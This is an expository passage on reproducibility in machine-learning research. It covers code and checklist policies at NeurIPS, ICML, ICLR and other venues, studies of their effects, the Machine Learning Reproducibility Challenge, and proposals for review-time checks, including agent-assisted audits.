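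The work of building a package is a more serious objection. Wang's agents spent $139.61 per paper on language-model use to build their packages, not counting GPUs or human checking. Each reuse by a Claude model saved $11 to $18, so the cost would be recovered after 8 to 13 uses. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is much cheaper to run, it would take 76 uses. Few papers will be reproduced that often. The better argument for packaging is that more reproduction attempts succeed, and that authors who build a package before submission may find their own mistakes, such as a learning rate that differs between the paper and the code.

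An unchanged image also preserves its faults. For example, an image of TensorFlow's official environment from July 2022 would still contain the cuDNN bug that NVIDIA had already fixed. Old images miss later security updates too, so it is safer to run them without access to private files or networks.

However, removing a fault can make a published number impossible to reproduce. For example, networks trained on digits without MNIST's rounding error do worse on the standard test. A reader needs the faulty version to reproduce the old score and the corrected version to find out whether the conclusion depends on the fault. Preserving the old environment keeps the faulty version available. In an early paper on Docker for research, Carl Boettiger also argued that reproducing results with the original software versions is often not enough, because later versions may have fixed bugs.

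Chris Drummond, whose papers include *Reproducible research: a minority opinion*, has made a more basic objection. He argues that rerunning identical code on identical data tests very little, and that a result gains support when it holds up under changes such as a new implementation. Raff and colleagues class his papers as opinion pieces that don't measure effects, but some of the evidence supports him. Gundersen's team warns that shared code may contain errors or may not implement the method in the paper, so running it successfully does not show that the finding is true. The problem with the IMDB reviews came to light through a reimplementation.

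A failed reimplementation is hard to interpret without the original code. Anyone with a working copy of Le and Mikolov's program could have shuffled the reviews and rerun it to see whether the error rate stayed near 7.42%.

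## Conference and journal rules on reproducibility

Most authors will never benefit enough from a complete record to justify the work of building it, so conferences and journals have tried to give them other reasons to do it. Many now ask for code, answers to a checklist, or both, but few check what they receive.

### The 2019 programme at NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a reproducibility checklist and a public challenge to reproduce its accepted papers. Under the policy, the organisers expected but did not require code from accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Pineau and colleagues compared the results with those of two other conferences.

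| Conference | Request to authors | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit code | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose by about 25 percentage points in a year. The policy probably contributed, but ICML reached 67% in the same year without expecting authors to provide code. The 40% figure is based on authors' own answers, and reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of those papers. If the reviewers missed nothing, the true share was about 29%.

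In a survey after the review period, reviewers said in 5,298 cases that a paper had come with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. In 3,881 cases, reviewers wished that missing code had been available.

Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again when they sent the final version, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. Almost all (97%) said they had clearly described their method. Although 87% said they had clearly defined the measures they reported, 36% answered that error bars did not apply to their results. Without error bars, a reader who gets a slightly different score cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance.

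Thirty-four per cent of reviewers found the answers to the 2019 checklist useful. Pineau's team found no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers. NeurIPS (2021) later introduced a broader checklist that also covers ethics and social impact and borrows some wording from the 2019 version.

### What conferences ask for in 2026

NeurIPS now requires the checklist and rejects without review any paper that omits it. However, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they need not read the supplementary material, where authors put their code.

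NeurIPS has slightly weakened its request for code. In 2020 it expected code from accepted papers, but now it only encourages authors to provide it. Authors whose code does not run by itself have to explain why, and NeurIPS gives special hardware and commercial libraries as possible reasons.

ICML says it will consider reproducibility and available code in its decisions, but lets each reviewer choose whether to look at the code. Its review form has separate ratings for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, but none for reproducibility. The form mentions reproducibility only in the scale for the overall recommendation, where "inadequate reproducibility" is one of several grounds for a score of 2 out of 6.

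One of ICML's rules also protects against lost code. When ICML accepts a paper, it publishes the original supplementary files on the reviewing website OpenReview. Code that the authors uploaded as a zip file therefore remains available if their own repository disappears, although the final version may differ.

ICLR invites authors to add a reproducibility statement that points to the relevant code, proofs and data descriptions. The statement is optional and does not count towards the page limit, a rule ICLR has kept for 2027. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences, is stricter. Authors have to justify any "no" answer on its checklist, and the organisers reject papers that systematically leave out the required sections or justifications.

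### Badges, reports and compulsory code

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe four reproducibility measures that the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) combines. The journal has a checklist and asks for structured abstracts that set out a paper's main components in a fixed order. It awards badges to papers with public data, public code or both, and to papers that other researchers have independently reproduced. It also publishes reproducibility reports, in which researchers present a public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test its results. These reports give researchers a publication for reproducing a paper.

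The pattern-recognition conference ICPR has offered a reproducibility badge since 2016. Specially appointed reviewers assess the code after the conference has accepted the paper, so their findings cannot affect the decision.

A few venues require authors to provide code, including the database conference VLDB and the security conference ASIACCS, though ASIACCS accepts valid reasons for not providing it. In 2026, ASIACCS did not evaluate the code it received, even to check whether it worked.

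### Testing the effect of checklists

Coakley and colleagues used their survey of 56,800 papers to test whether checklists improved documentation. For each of seven items, such as code or dataset splits, they compared the yearly change in the share of papers that included it before and after each conference introduced its rule. The last column of the table gives the number of items whose trend improved.

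| Conference | Rule | First year | Years of data under the rule | Items with a better trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist | 2019 | 6 | 5 of 7 |
| AAAI | Checklist | 2021 | 4 | 1 of 7 |
| IJCAI | Checklist | 2021 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| ICLR | Optional statement | 2022 | 3 | 3 of 7 |
| ICML | Checklist | 2023 | 2 | 2 of 7 |

Fifteen of the 35 trends improved, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. Documentation had been improving for years before the first checklist. Two members of the team, Odd Erik Gundersen and Holger Hoos, had co-written the article that introduced JAIR's four measures, so they had no obvious motive to find that checklists do not help.

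Hardware descriptions were the exception, since their trend improved at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that described their hardware grew by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year after it. The checklist asks authors about computing resources, and asking directly does seem to get more of them to report their hardware. The share of NeurIPS papers with a link to code grew by 5.0 points a year before the checklist and by 4.9 points a year after it.

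The test compares yearly trends, so it can miss a single jump, such as the one Pineau's team measured in 2019. The ICML trend after 2023 is based on only two years of data. Some items also had little room to improve, because most papers already used open datasets. The results are strong evidence against a large general effect, but they do not rule out a modest one at NeurIPS.

Iversen and colleagues write that organisers rarely verify checklists against the code, because reading an unfamiliar program takes volunteer reviewers too long. This is probably one reason the checklists have a weak effect. All the NeurIPS 2025 papers they audited had been through the checklist process, but only 8% had complete code.

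Checking authors' checklist answers against the paper alone does not solve the problem. The NeurIPS Checklist Assistant, a tool based on a language model, compares the two but does not run any code. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which the tool's assessments became more favourable after researchers rewrote the explanations accompanying the answers but left the manuscripts unchanged.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

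The third part of the 2019 programme continues as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR in 2018, according to the NeurIPS blog post *MLRC 2026*. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results, often as part of a university course. The organisers later looked for studies that also tested a paper's claims in new settings. Since 2023 they have published the studies through *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal.

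In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, to be presented in Sydney on 10 December. The audit by Iversen's team won the best paper award.

The track's sixteen papers cover a tiny part of the field. The five conferences in Coakley's study published 12,026 papers in 2024, or about 750 for each paper in the track. Two pairs of the accepted papers examine the same original work. In 2019, participants signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 papers that NeurIPS accepted (12%), and reviewers assessed 84 reports. The challenge now covers fewer papers in more depth, because every paper has to pass a journal's peer review. The Hugging Face challenge covered far more papers in less depth, with an automated judge.

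The track also excludes the results most likely to have decayed, because NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires submissions to concern work published since 2025. A study that recovered a result from 2017 would have to be published elsewhere. The organisers recommend that participants deposit their code in Software Heritage, which should make the new studies easier to repeat.

### Proposals for checking at review

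Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two checks that do not require authors to release their training code.

The first is a check of experiment logs. Authors would submit the logs and learning curves behind their main results, and reviewers would compare them with the paper. Most researchers already record this information with free tools, and logs seldom contain anything private.

In the second check, a reviewer would recompute the scores. Authors would supply the network's saved predictions and a short program that scores them, ideally in an online notebook that needs no installation. The reviewer could then tell, for example, whether a column headed "accuracy" averages over all photographs or over categories. Five experienced reviewers tested the procedure on two scripts. The short one took about five minutes and the long one between 45 minutes and an hour.

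At those speeds, recomputing one script for each of the 23,918 submissions to ICML 2026 would take reviewers about 2,000 hours if every script were short and 18,000 to 24,000 if every script were long. Checking only accepted papers would take less time, but the results would come too late to affect acceptance.

Neither check can show that the training was sound. A dishonest author could forge the predictions, and a network trained on the test data would pass both. Hicsonmez's team acknowledges these limits but argues that the checks would still catch honest mistakes and make fraud harder to excuse. They also want reviewers to confirm, by the time a conference opens, that any promised repository contains code. They found repositories still marked "code coming soon" after more than a year.

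Coding agents could check more than this. Dong and colleagues audited papers at the STAI-X conference after acceptance, and authors could not publish until they had resolved every problem. An agent examined the code, people approved its requests to the authors, and the authors replied or made repairs before the agent checked again. The team raised 20 problems in ten of the 36 papers and eventually closed all of them, although some results remained unverified.

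When the team later repeated the audits of those ten papers, the median audit took 40 minutes. At that speed, auditing 12,026 papers would take about 8,000 hours of computing, which many machines could share. Finding enough people would be harder, since at STAI-X people approved every request and compared every reproduced figure with the original.

An audit's results also depend on what authors declare. In the repeated audits, the agent asked for action on 58% of tables and figures when it had the authors' completed forms, and on 72% when the forms were blank. These percentages do not show whether the completed forms prevented needless requests or led the agent to overlook real problems.

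Conferences could also create a track for refutations, where researchers could report that a published claim is wrong. NeurIPS already has parts of one. Its reproducibility track accepts failed reproductions, and one of the track's award-winning papers, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, criticises claims about a popular way of generating text. Its main track has a category for negative results, but the conference warns authors that the standard will be high. A refutation track would need to let the original authors reply, because refutations can be wrong too, as the ICML challenge's withdrawn verdict shows.

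### The case against compulsory code

When NeurIPS introduced its policy, researchers objected that some data are confidential, particularly in medicine and finance. Others pointed out that companies own some of the software and that few reviewers could rerun a very large experiment. IJCAI still cites privacy and ownership as reasons for not strictly requiring code. Instead, it asks that results be reproducible in principle, meaning that the paper must describe the algorithm well enough for others to reimplement it. Chris Drummond argues that compulsory code would mean judging papers only by narrow technical criteria.

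Reviewer workload is a strong practical objection. A program may take months to write, and a reviewer with several papers cannot read it all.

Some of these objections have partial answers. Pineau's team suggests that authors with confidential data add results on a public dataset. Confidential data is rarely a reason to withhold code. Coakley's team thinks the easiest place to improve is papers that use open datasets but share no code. They propose that sharing should be the default and that authors who cannot share should explain why. This would permit exceptions for private data and company secrets, but someone would have to judge the explanations.

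### What authors gain and lose

Authors may benefit from sharing code. Papers with shared code are cited more than twice as often on average, and papers submitted with code to NeurIPS 2019 received higher reviewer scores, though both findings are only correlations.

Researchers gain less from checking other people's work than from publishing new work, because reviewers usually reward novelty and a reproduction seldom offers a new method or a record score. NeurIPS gives this as a reason for moving the reproducibility challenge into a journal and then into the conference itself.

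Researchers also risk little by publishing a wrong result. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, among AI and machine-learning publications. Some of the retracted papers received up to eight times more citations after the retraction. At that rate, about one of the 2,226 papers in the ICML challenge would be retracted, although participants marked at least one claim as false or contested in 23% of them. Many of those claims deserve only a correction, and some of the verdicts are probably mistaken, but the difference is still very large.

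A high score that nobody can reproduce can also keep other work from being published, because reviewers may reject a new method that does not beat it. Hicsonmez's team knows researchers who refuse to compare their methods with any paper that lacks code. The team prefers a milder rule, under which authors would list verified results separately in their tables and reviewers could give those comparisons more weight.
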